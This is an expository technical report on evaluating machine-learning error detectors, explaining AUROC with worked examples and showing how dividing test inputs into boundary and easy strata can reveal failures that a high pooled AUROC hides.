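# Evaluating Uncertainty and Error Detectors Separately on Boundary and Easy Inputs

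## What does an error detector do, and what does AUROC measure?

An error detector gives each output of a machine-learning model a score that is meant to be higher when the output is wrong. Engineers use these scores to decide which outputs a system can act on and which should go to a person or a slower model. They usually judge a detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), computed over a whole test set. They can instead divide the test inputs into those close to a point where the label changes and those far from it, and measure the detector on each group. The two methods can give very different results for the same detector.

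*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is a typical example. Its base model is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. The classifier computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the largest. It misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The paper's simplest error score is one minus the largest probability, so a photograph that the classifier calls a cat with probability 0.98 scores 0.02, and one that it calls a cat with probability 0.40 scores 0.60. This score had an AUROC of 0.923.

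The "base model" is the model whose outputs someone wants to check. Each of its test outputs has an error label, which is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The detector has to work without this label, since in actual use nobody knows the right answer yet. It flags every output whose score is at or above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of the base model's errors that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. "Positive" always means an error by the base model, even if the base model is a medical test that has its own positives.

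### From six scores to an AUROC

Suppose six images have scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, and the base model got the image at 0.60 and one of the two at 0.30 wrong. A threshold above 0.60 flags none of them, and lowering it past each score flags more images.

| Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.60 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
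| 0.60 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate, on the vertical axis, against the false-positive rate. For these six images, the curve rises to 0.5, runs right to 0.25, goes diagonally to the top because the two images at 0.30 cross the threshold together, and then follows the top edge. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 0.5 under the flat stretch, plus 0.25 × 0.75 under the diagonal, plus 0.5 × 1 under the top edge, for a total of 0.8125.

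Counting pairs gives the same number. Two errors and four correct outputs make eight pairs with one of each. The error at 0.60 outscores all four correct outputs. The error at 0.30 outscores two of them, ties with one and loses to the one at 0.45. With a tie counting as one half, the errors win 6.5 pairs out of 8, which is again 0.8125. In general:

AUROC = (pairs in which the error scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of errors × number of correct outputs)

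AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as one half. The area under the ROC curve equals this probability because each time the threshold drops past a correct output, the curve steps right at a height equal to the share of errors that scored higher than that output. The area under each step therefore represents the pairs in which an error outscores that correct output, and the steps together account for every pair of an error and a correct output once. When the two scores tie, the curve moves diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal counts the tie as one half.

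An AUROC of 1 means that every error scores higher than every correct output, 0.5 is what random scores would give, and a value below 0.5 means that errors tend to score lower than correct outputs. Gogulapati's 708 errors and 9,292 correct outputs form about 6.6 million pairs. An AUROC of 0.923 means that the correct output scored higher than the error in about half a million of them, but it does not identify which images are in those pairs.

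The test in this form goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the largest class probability as the score and reported AUROCs of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. In a footnote they offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 90% and above is excellent, 80 to 90% is good and 50 to 60% is a fail. Their simple score has aged well. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared detectors from several research fields that had rarely competed directly, and the plain softmax score came out best overall. (Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's raw class scores, its logits, into probabilities.)

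### What changes an AUROC and what does not

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores above, taking their logarithms, or applying any other increasing function to all of them leaves it unchanged. AUROC therefore doesn't measure whether the scores are believable as probabilities. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed three sets of predicted probabilities that all had an AUROC of 0.825, although their calibration slopes, which should be near 1, were 0.52, 1.04 and 2.08. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned its wrong predictions an average probability of 86%, but the detector still reached an AUROC of 97% because the correct predictions tended to have even higher probabilities.

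AUROC also doesn't depend on the overall error rate. Suppose each of the four correct images above appears four times. The error rate falls from one in three to one in nine, but the errors now win 26 of 32 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.8125. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing test sets with different error rates. It is less useful to someone reviewing flagged outputs, because the share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. Baygin and colleagues show this effect by holding the true-positive and false-positive rates fixed and varying only how common the positives are. The share of flags that are right falls from 88.9% when half of all cases are positive to 0.8% when one in a thousand is.

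That invariance holds only if the extra correct outputs have the same distribution of scores as the old ones. If we instead add four very easy images, all classified correctly with a score of 0.01, both errors outscore all four. This adds eight winning pairs, and the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 14.5 out of 16, or 0.91. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, the detector goes from good to excellent, even though it ranks the original six images exactly as before.

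So an AUROC depends on both the detector and the mix of inputs. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give the example of a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. Its AUROC reflects the benchmark's proportions of blur, noise and other damage, which will differ from those a camera encounters in use. They also note that the rule about transformations does not extend to applying a different increasing transformation to each group of inputs. Doing so keeps the order within every group but can change the overall AUROC, because it can reorder pairs whose members come from different groups.

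A detector's AUROC can vary greatly with the kind of input. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma 3 27B paraphrases of each question and used the disagreement among its answers as an error score. The AUROC was 0.761 on trivia questions but 0.334, well below chance, on school mathematics problems. Some of that drop may come from the error labels, since the study counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which is a crude test for arithmetic. Even so, no single AUROC could have described this detector's performance on both tasks.

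Two detectors are comparable by AUROC only if they check the same base model. Some detection methods alter the classifier, for instance by changing its training, and so alter which errors there are to detect. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that makes the classifier worse can raise the detector's AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

### The usual detectors

Most detectors in common use rely on the base model's output probabilities. The opening example used one minus the maximum softmax probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all classes. The margin is the gap between the model's scores for its first and second choices, and a small margin counts as a warning. These three measures can disagree. For example, a ten-class model might give one photograph 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, and another 0.5 for cat with the rest spread evenly over the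 other nine classes. The maximum probability is the same for both. The cat-or-dog photograph is more suspect by margin (0 against 0.44) but less suspect by entropy (0.69 against 1.79). In practice such conflicts often matter little. In Gogulapati's test, for example, entropy had an AUROC of 0.9233, against 0.9230 for the maximum probability.

Other detectors measure disagreement. Some use an ensemble, which is a set of models that do the same task, often copies trained from different random starting points, and flag inputs on which the models disagree. For language models, the usual method is to sample several answers to one question and group them by meaning. A related method is to change the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on image classifiers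 with small rotations, blur and similar changes. On clean images, it detected errors less well than the maximum softmax probability in every family of models and took several times as much computation, though it helped on some noisy images and on images that an attacker had manipulated.

Disagreement among repeated samples doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Taparia and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster" when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, but the reference answer is "The Kentuckian".

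Another kind of error detector is a learned probe, a small classifier trained on the base model's internal activations with known errors as examples. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a logistic regression fitted separately at each layer. Probes can catch errors that the model's stated confidence misses. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small language model that treated a week as 30 days, answered 7,800 instead of 1,820 and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The probe scored that answer at 0.932 on a scale from 0 to 1. But probes trained on mathematics barely beat chance on a set of commonsense questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, and probes trained on those questions reached only 0.63 to 0.69.

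### Boundaries, strata and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its top two classes tie, so a slight change to the input can flip the predicted label. The correct label also changes at a boundary, which may differ from the classifier's. If the correct label changes when a measurement reaches 50 but the model's prediction changes at 55, the model misclassifies every input between 50 and 55.

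A stratum is a group of test inputs defined by a stated rule, such as a range of distances to a boundary. The boundary region is the stratum near the point where the correct or predicted label changes, and the easy region is the stratum far from it. Researchers measure nearness in several ways, such as by margin or by how much human annotators agree. Pooled AUROC uses every pair of an error and a correct output in the test set, including pairs from different strata. Within-stratum AUROC uses only pairs from the same stratum.

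Inputs near a boundary can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the labels themselves, as with a photograph so blurred that people cannot agree whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a better model could not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data should shrink it. The entropy of a prediction is high in either case. With an ensemble there is a standard way to split it, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out:

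entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The average entropy represents the aleatoric part, and the mutual information represents the epistemic part, because it measures how much the members disagree. If two members both give cat and dog even odds, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one member is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, the average prediction and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

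The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not firm, and Gillis and Trappenberg themselves call it a modelling convention. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner left with two possible explanations, each certain of the opposite answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement between the explanations, and almost none if it means the number of explanations that remain possible. They also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. Calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" also needs qualification, because measuring an additional feature of the input can reduce it, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not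 aleatoric remains after any amount of further data of the kind met in use, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. This report therefore uses a relative working definition, in which aleatoric uncertainty is what remains for the best possible model given the same input.

A detector can reach a high pooled AUROC by separating errors from correct outputs among inputs of similar difficulty, or mostly by separating hard inputs from easy ones. The second task is easier, and doing it well is of little use to someone who already knows that an input is hard. A single AUROC over all inputs does not distinguish the two. In medical image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a scan, *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports AUROCs in a narrow band around the boundaries that are consistently lower than the AUROC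 for the whole image. How much of such a gap is due to the particular detector, and how much would appear with any detector, depends first on where the evaluator draws the band.

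## How are test inputs divided into boundary and easy regions?

Evaluators divide test inputs using four kinds of rules, which measure an input's distance to the model's decision boundary, the agreement among the labels of similar inputs, the agreement among people who label the input, or, for pixels in an image, the distance to an object's outline. Some rules need only the model, the input and data collected earlier, so a deployed system can apply them to new inputs. Others need the input's correct label or a panel of annotators, so they can be used only on test sets. Results for the boundary region can guide how a system handles a new output only if the system can tell whether the new input lies in that region.

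### Distance to the model's own boundary

In most neural classifiers the last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector h, and the last layer computes a logit for each class c:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is the weight vector for class c, and b_c is a constant. Any two classes a and c tie on a flat surface in feature space. If the model predicts a, the distance from h to that surface is

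(z_a − z_c) ÷ ‖w_a − w_c‖

The formula divides by ‖w_a − w_c‖ because moving one unit straight towards the surface reduces the gap between the logits by that amount. The distance to the model's boundary is the smallest value the formula gives for any class c other than a, and it is exact in feature space.

The nearest boundary can be with a class other than the model's second choice. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1.5 for ship. The difference between the weight vectors has length 0.5 for cat and dog, and 1.5 for cat and ship. The distance is then 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 to the dog boundary but 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3 to the ship boundary. The margin is the gap of 2 between the cat and dog logits, so it doesn't take the ship boundary into account. It is still a good substitute for the distance when all pairs of weight vectors are about equally far apart. *Detecting Brittle Decisions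 for Free* (2024) used the margin to find images that a small deliberate change could push across the boundary, and using the exact distance instead made a negligible difference to the results.

Feature space is not input space, though, and a small change to a photograph can move its feature vector a long way. A more direct measure is the size of the smallest change δ to the input x that changes the model's label:

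minimum of ‖δ‖ such that label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

For a deep network, evaluators have to search for this change or approximate its size. Let g(x) be the gap between two logits, seen as a function of the input. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), which studies how storing a network's weights at lower precision moves its boundaries, uses the approximation

|g(x)| ÷ ‖∇g(x)‖

The length of the gradient ∇g(x) is the fastest rate at which the gap changes as the input moves. Dividing the gap by this rate gives an estimated distance to the boundary, so a gap of 2 and a rate of 0.5 per unit give a distance of 4. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the corresponding step along one chosen direction and keeps the terms that a linear approximation drops. Those terms can make the true distance shorter or longer than the estimate, and they usually matter less when the boundary is close.

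Some inputs cannot change continuously. In *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2022) study a model that assigns short DNA sequences to one of three viruses. They measure a sequence's distance to the boundary as the number of letters that must change to reach it. They have no efficient way to compute this distance exactly, but the distance to any sequence with a different predicted label is an upper limit.

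The simplest rule of this family sorts inputs into confidence bands, for example 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9 and above 0.9. With two classes, the larger probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits, so the cutoffs at 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to logit gaps of about 0.85 and 2.20. With more classes, the correspondence is only rough. Confidence bands also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles every logit and pushes the confidences towards 1, but it doesn't change the decision boundaries or an input's distance to them in feature space.

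A system can compute all of these measures during deployment, although the gradient requires access to the network's internals and searching for the smallest change can be slow. The measures locate where the model's answer changes, which may be far from where the correct answer changes.

### Agreement among neighbours

Neighbour rules find the k stored examples most similar to an input and count their labels. *A Novel Random Forest Dissimilarity Measure for Multi-View Learning* (2020) defines the usual measure, k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN), as the share of those examples whose label differs from the input's correct label. One minus kDN is a form of label purity. *Improved Sample Type Identification for Multi-Class Imbalanced Classification* describes a related scheme by Napierala and Stefanowski with four types. An example is safe if most neighbours share its class, borderline if the classes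 are about evenly mixed, rare if most neighbours belong to another class, and an outlier if all of them do. The scheme began with examples of the less common class but also works for the more common one.

For a problem with two classes and k = 10, three inputs might look like this:

| Neighbours that share the input's label | Purity | kDN | Type | Share of the neighbours' most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
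| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | safe | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | borderline | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | rare | 0.8 |

The input with two agreeing neighbours has the highest kDN, but it lies well inside the other class, since its neighbours mostly agree with one another and disagree with it. It is either a real exception or mislabelled. An evaluator who puts every input with a high kDN into the boundary region mixes such cases with inputs whose neighbours are divided between the classes, so the last column distinguishes the two.

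kDN needs the correct label, so it works only on test sets. *NObSP* (2026) replaces the correct label with the predicted one:

purity = (neighbours whose true label equals the predicted label) ÷ k

A system can compute this for a new input using only the prediction and a store of labelled training examples. A confident prediction with low purity is a sign of overconfidence. But the measure cannot detect every error. If the model gives the third input in the table the other class's label, the prediction is wrong but matches the labels of eight of the input's ten neighbours.

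Class sizes also affect the counts. If one class has nine times as many examples as the other, an input of the smaller class would have a kDN of about 0.9 even if the classes were scattered at random. *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection* (2022) therefore divides kDN by the share of the data that belongs to the opposite class, so random scatter gives 1 for either class. It also counts the examples that lie closer to the input than its "nearest enemy", the closest example of the opposite class. One mislabeled example near the input can change this count completely.

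Karr and colleagues count neighbours differently. A neighbour of a DNA sequence is any sequence that differs from it in one letter, and what counts is the label that the model itself gives to each neighbour. Boundary Status is the number of other labels that appear among the neighbours. Neighbor Similarity is one minus the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the input's own label and the labels of its neighbours. If s is the share of neighbours that get the same label as the input, this works out as

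Neighbor Similarity = 1 − √(1 − √s)

Each sequence in the test had 404 neighbours, and a single neighbour with a different prediction lowers the value from 1 to 0.96. Of 5,869 sequences, 1,791 had at least one such neighbour. The model misclassified 39% of those and 9% of the rest. Calculating the value takes many runs of the model, but a sample of 20 neighbours estimated the full value to within about 5%. The calculation needs no correct labels, so a system can use it on new inputs. These two measures belong with the distances to the model's own boundary, despite the word "neighbour", because they don't use the true labels.

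### Disagreement among people

When several people label the same input, the share who choose each class forms a label distribution. CIFAR-10H supplies labels from about fifty people for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 30 of 50 people call a photograph a cat and 20 call it a dog, its label purity (the share who chose the most common label) is 0.6, and the entropy of the distribution is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes. An evaluator can place every image with a purity below a threshold such as 0.8 in the boundary region. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead measures the share of annotators who disagree with the data set's official label. If the official label of this photograph is dog, its disagreement is 0.6 because 30 of the 50 people chose cat, and its purity is also 0.6.

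Many data sets have only a few annotators per input, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that an input is easy. If one person in five would call an image a dog and the rest would call it a cat, three random annotators will be unanimous about 52% of the time, and about half of such images would end up in the easy region by chance. Annotators also disagree through carelessness or unclear instructions, so a divided vote does not prove that the image is ambiguous.

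A cruder version is an ambiguity label, a yes-or-no mark of whether an input has more than one defensible answer. Annotators can supply it, or researchers can create ambiguous inputs on purpose, for instance by blending two handwritten digits. None of this information is available for a new input until a panel of people has labeled it, and by then the error detector is largely unnecessary. Some systems could use a second model trained to predict human disagreement, but its predictions would also need testing.

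### Distance to an outline in an image

In segmentation the boundary is a visible contour, such as the edge of a tumour. The distance for pixel i is its distance to the closest point j on the contour:

d(i) = minimum over j of ‖i − j‖

The boundary region is the band of pixels with d(i) no greater than a chosen radius r. If the contour comes from an expert's reference outline, the rule works only on test images. If the contour comes from the model's prediction, a system can apply the rule to new scans, but a tumour that the model misses entirely has no predicted outline, so its pixels may lie far from any band.

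A boundary band of fixed radius covers a larger share of a thin structure than of a wide one. A band extending 3 pixels to each side of the outline leaves most of a disc with a 50-pixel radius in the easy region, but it covers all of a blood vessel 4 pixels wide. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* therefore treats thin structures as a separate group from boundary and interior pixels. It also compares the reference outline with a second observer's, since experts often place the edge in different spots. This comparison connects the distance-based rule to human disagreement.

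### DAUC: sorting flagged inputs by cause

A detector may flag an input for reasons that have nothing to do with a boundary. DAUC, a method that Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, introduced, takes the inputs that an uncertainty score has flagged and sorts them into out-of-distribution inputs, boundary inputs and inputs from regions where the model often errs. It compares the input's feature vector with those of stored examples by means of a kernel, a function that is larger the closer two vectors are. The density of a set of examples near x is the average of the kernel over that set. The first score is

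out-of-distribution score = 1 ÷ (density of training examples near x)

and DAUC treats x as out of distribution if the density there is lower than at any training example. For the other two scores, it groups a separate set of labelled validation examples by their correct class and their predicted class. Let P(c, d) be the density near x of examples of class c that the model labelled d. If the model predicts class p for x, then

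boundary score = sum over c ≠ p of P(c, c)

misclassification score = sum over c ≠ p of P(c, p)

Suppose the model calls a photograph a cat. The photograph's boundary score is high if it resembles dogs that the model correctly called dogs, and its misclassification score is high if it resembles dogs that the model wrongly called cats. An input can exceed both thresholds or neither. A deployed system can compute all the scores because they rely on the input's predicted label and on labels collected earlier. One weakness is that the scores are averaged within each group, so if the validation set contains only one dog that the model called a cat, that dog counts as much as the whole group of correctly labelled dogs.

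In the first of their small 2022 experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on points in a plane that formed two interlocking half-moons, plus a small separate cluster for each class. The classifier made errors near its boundary and also misclassified the two clusters. DAUC assigned the clusters to the misclassification group rather than the boundary group. This fits how the errors could be fixed, since shifting the line slightly would correct some boundary errors, but the clusters needed a different kind of model.

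The second experiment used Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificially ambiguous ones, and added pictures of clothing to the test set as out-of-distribution inputs. DAUC reached F1 scores of 1.000 for out-of-distribution inputs, 0.961 for boundary inputs and 0.924 for misclassified ones. (F1 combines the share of a group that the method finds with the share of inputs it places in that group that belong there, and 1 is perfect.) On a similar set built from CIFAR-10 photographs, the scores fell to 0.887 for boundary inputs and 0.705 for misclassified ones. The ambiguous images in both data sets were made by blending, so the results show how well DAUC recognizes blends more than how well it recognizes naturally ambiguous images.

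Sun and colleagues then used the categories to compare detectors on Dirty-MNIST. The 5% of inputs with the highest uncertainty under an ensemble were almost all pictures of clothing. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, ranked some of the clothing among the inputs with the lowest uncertainty. Two detectors can therefore flag the same number of inputs but from quite different regions.

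### When the rules disagree

The rules contradict one another when the model's boundary lies far from the true one. Suppose the correct label again changes at a measurement of 50, but a badly trained model changes its prediction only at 80. An evaluator who counts inputs within 5 units of a boundary as the boundary region gets these results:

| Measurement | Model's answer | Distance to true boundary | Distance to model's boundary | Region by true boundary | Region by model's boundary |
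|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | right | 20 | 50 | easy | easy |
| 52 | wrong | 2 | 28 | boundary | easy |
| 65 | wrong | 15 | 15 | easy | easy |
| 78 | wrong | 28 | 2 | easy | boundary |
| 82 | right | 32 | 2 | easy | boundary |

The input at 52 is a close call in reality, but the model treats it as clear. The input at 78 is clear in reality, but the model gets it wrong close to its own boundary, where a margin would flag the error. The model also gets the input at 65 wrong, and that input lies in the easy region by either rule.

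Real models make errors of this sort too. In the DNA test, 382 of the 1,081 errors had no neighbour that the model labelled differently. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) likewise shows that scores based on ambiguity between classes gave low uncertainty to misclassified inputs far from the model's boundary. Scores based on an input's atypicality caught errors far from the training data but underrated the uncertainty near the boundary.

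A model can even lose its boundary as it becomes less accurate. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, randomly altered letters in the DNA training sequences and retrained four kinds of classifier. When the chance of altering each letter reached about 0.75, accuracy collapsed and the classifiers predicted the same virus for almost every input. With further damage, more and more inputs shared a predicted label with all their neighbours, which placed them in the easy region as defined by the model's own boundary.

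Researchers can measure an input's distance to the true boundary directly only in simulated data, where they set the boundary themselves. In other data, they can estimate the distance from neighbours' true labels or human votes. If a test set has both a margin and one of these estimates, the inputs on which the two conflict are worth putting in a separate stratum, because confident errors on inputs near the true boundary would appear there.

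### The effect of k, the embedding and the cut-off

Within one family of methods, the settings can move an input from one region to the other. Suppose a data set has eight photographs of a rare breed of dog, surrounded by photographs of cats. With k = 5, all of a dog's nearest neighbours can be other dogs of that breed, for a purity of 1. With k = 50, the seven other dogs give a purity of only 0.14 if the remaining neighbours are cats. A small k, however, makes the estimate noisy. If the true share of agreeing labels around an input is 0.6, an estimate from ten neighbours has a standard error of about 0.15, so values of 0.5 and 0.7 are hardly distinguishable. *Dynamic disagreeing neighbors* (Aceña, Lancho and colleagues, 2025) criticises kDN for its fixed k and its coarse scale of only k + 1 possible values. The paper's alternative adapts the neighbourhood to the local density and weights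 neighbours by distance. Across 65 two-class data sets, it tracked classifiers' performance more stably.

Which examples count as near depends on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each input. *A Novel Random Forest Dissimilarity Measure* shows an example whose kDN is about 1 in one set of features and about 0 in another. With raw pixels, a white cat on snow may have polar bears as its neighbours, while a trained network's features may place it among cats. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* measures the difficulty of the data with kDN on pixels, and the difficulty for the model with neighbour votes at successive layers of the network.

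The choice of cut-off matters most when many inputs lie close to it. An input with six agreeing neighbours out of ten falls in the easy region if the purity limit is 0.5, but in the boundary region if the limit is 0.7. An extreme cut-off can also leave too few cases to compare. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* varied the size of image change that counts as small, and the numbers of vulnerable and safe images became too unequal below 2/255 or above 16/255.

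### Strata made from the score under test

If an evaluator tests the margin as an error detector and also uses it to form the strata, every input in the boundary region has a small margin by definition. This removes most of the differences that the detector relies on, so the detector's AUROC within each stratum moves towards 0.5 as the strata narrow, however well it ranks the whole test set. The drop in AUROC follows from the choice of strata, which makes the evaluation circular.

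Dividing inputs by a different score from the one being tested may not avoid circularity. With two classes, such as lesion and background in segmentation, entropy, margin and maximum probability all put the inputs in the same order, so strata based on any of them are circular for the others. In the DNA test, Neighbor Similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with the model's largest probability and an almost identical ROC curve, although it looks more independent. Using neighbours in the base model's own feature space is circular to a lesser degree, since inputs with similar features get similar logits. Using an embedding from a separate model reduces this dependence on the base model, and using human votes reduces it further.

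Wrong labels can also create circularity. If a clear photograph of a cat has the official label "dog", its neighbours are nearly all labelled "cat", so its kDN is close to 1. The model's answer, "cat", counts as an error. The wrong label has therefore both put the image in the hardest stratum and created an error there that no detector should flag. Using the neighbours' most common label to place the image would move it to the easy region, but the model's correct answer would still count as an error.

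Strata based on the margin are still useful for testing a different detector. If a learned probe separates errors from correct outputs among inputs with nearly equal margins, it has information that the margin lacks.

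## How can a high pooled AUROC hide failure near the boundary?

Suppose a base model processes 10,000 test inputs. It makes 90 errors on the 9,000 inputs that an evaluator puts in the easy region (1%) and 400 errors on the 1,000 in the boundary region (40%). A detector that recognises only the region scores every boundary input 1 and every easy input 0. All scores within a region tie, so the within-stratum AUROC is 0.5 in both, no better than random scores. The pooled AUROC is still 0.877, which counts as good on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

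The 0.877 comes almost entirely from pairs that match an error in the boundary region with a correct output in the easy region. These pairs make up about three-quarters of the total, and the detector ranks all of them correctly.

### The decomposition

Pooled AUROC compares a randomly chosen error with a randomly chosen correct output. Let e_g be the share of all errors that lie in stratum g, and c_h the share of all correct outputs that lie in stratum h. The evaluator draws the error and the correct output independently, so the chance that the error comes from g and the correct output from h is e_g × c_h. Let A_gh be the probability that an error from g outscores a correct output from h, with ties counting as one half. Adding up all the combinations gives

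pooled AUROC = sum over all g and h of e_g × c_h × A_gh

If g and h are the same stratum, A_gh is the within-stratum AUROC. If they differ, A_gh is a cross-stratum term, the same calculation with errors from one stratum and correct outputs from the other.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-stratum term under the name xAUC and proved the decomposition. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in clinical data, writes out the four terms for two groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, derive the formula for any number of clusters. Kallus and Zhou's version already allows any number of groups, though Sudjianto and Liu describe theirs as the first formal decomposition of this kind.

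Kallus and Zhou's main example, from their work on fairness, shows how much the cross terms can differ from the within-group AUROCs. They trained a model on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,167 people with criminal records, to give higher scores to people who would not reoffend. The AUROC was 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among white people, so by this measure the model did slightly better for Black people. But a Black person who did not reoffend outscored a white person who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%, a gap that the within-group AUROCs do not show.

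The COMPAS scores were also well calibrated in each group, so the two cross terms can differ widely even when the scores are calibrated. The detector that only recognises the region is an extreme case. If it gave scores of 0.40 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, its scores would equal the error rates of the two regions, and its cross terms would still be 1 and 0.

### Two detectors on the same 10,000 inputs

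The base model makes 490 errors and 9,510 correct outputs, which form 4,659,900 pairs of one error and one correct output. Two more detectors, A and B, also rank every boundary input above every easy one, as the first detector does. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 in the easy region and 0.5 in the boundary region, while detector B has 0.6 and 0.9. The last three columns show how much each kind of pair contributes to the pooled AUROC.

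| Error from | Correct output from | Pairs | Share of pairs | Region only | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 801,900 | 0.172 | 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.086 | 0.95 × 0.172 = 0.163 | 0.6 × 0.172 = 0.103 |
| boundary | easy | 3,564,000 | 0.765 | 1 × 0.765 = 0.765 | 1 × 0.765 = 0.765 | 1 × 0.765 = 0.765 |
| easy | boundary | 54,000 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boundary | boundary | 240,000 | 0.052 | 0.5 × 0.052 = 0.026 | 0.5 × 0.052 = 0.026 | 0.9 × 0.052 = 0.046 |
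| **Pooled AUROC** | | | | **0.877** | **0.954** | **0.914** |

Detector A has a clearly higher pooled AUROC than B, but it cannot separate correct from incorrect predictions near the boundary, where 82% of the errors occur. B separates them well there.

Pairs inside the boundary region make up only 5.2% of the total because each pair combines an error with a correct output. The region contains 82% of the errors but only 6.3% of the correct outputs, and 0.82 × 0.063 is about 0.052. Raising the AUROC in the boundary region from 0.5 to 1 would therefore add only 0.026 to the pooled figure. The same improvement in the easy region would add 0.086, although that region has fewer than a quarter as many errors. These weights depend on the mix of inputs. With 2,000 boundary inputs instead of 1,000 and the same error rates, B would have the higher pooled AUROC.

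A high pooled AUROC could hide even worse boundary performance than A's. Suppose a detector ranks the 90 easy errors first, then the 600 correct boundary outputs, then the 400 boundary errors, and last the 8,910 correct easy outputs. Its AUROC on the boundary region is 0, because it ranks every correct output there above every error. Those are the only pairs it misranks, and they make up about 5.2% of all pairs of an error and a correct output, so its pooled AUROC is about 0.948.

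The same reasoning gives a guarantee. If pairs inside a stratum make up a share w of all pairs, the shortfall of the pooled AUROC from 1 is at least w times the shortfall inside the stratum. Hence

within-stratum AUROC ≥ 1 − (1 − pooled AUROC) ÷ w

In this example, the boundary region's AUROC is guaranteed to be above chance only if the pooled AUROC exceeds 0.974. If the pooled AUROC is exactly 1, every within-group and cross-group term must also be 1, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* notes for two groups, which rules out failure in any region.

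### How much the region alone is worth

An evaluator can work out in advance what pooled AUROC a detector would get for recognising the region and nothing else. Such a detector has only two scores, so its ROC curve has a single corner, and the area under it is

½ × (1 + share of errors in the boundary region − share of correct outputs in the boundary region)

For the 10,000 inputs, this baseline is ½ × (1 + 0.816 − 0.063) = 0.877. A gains 0.077 over it, all in the easy region. B gains 0.038, with slightly more than half coming from the boundary region.

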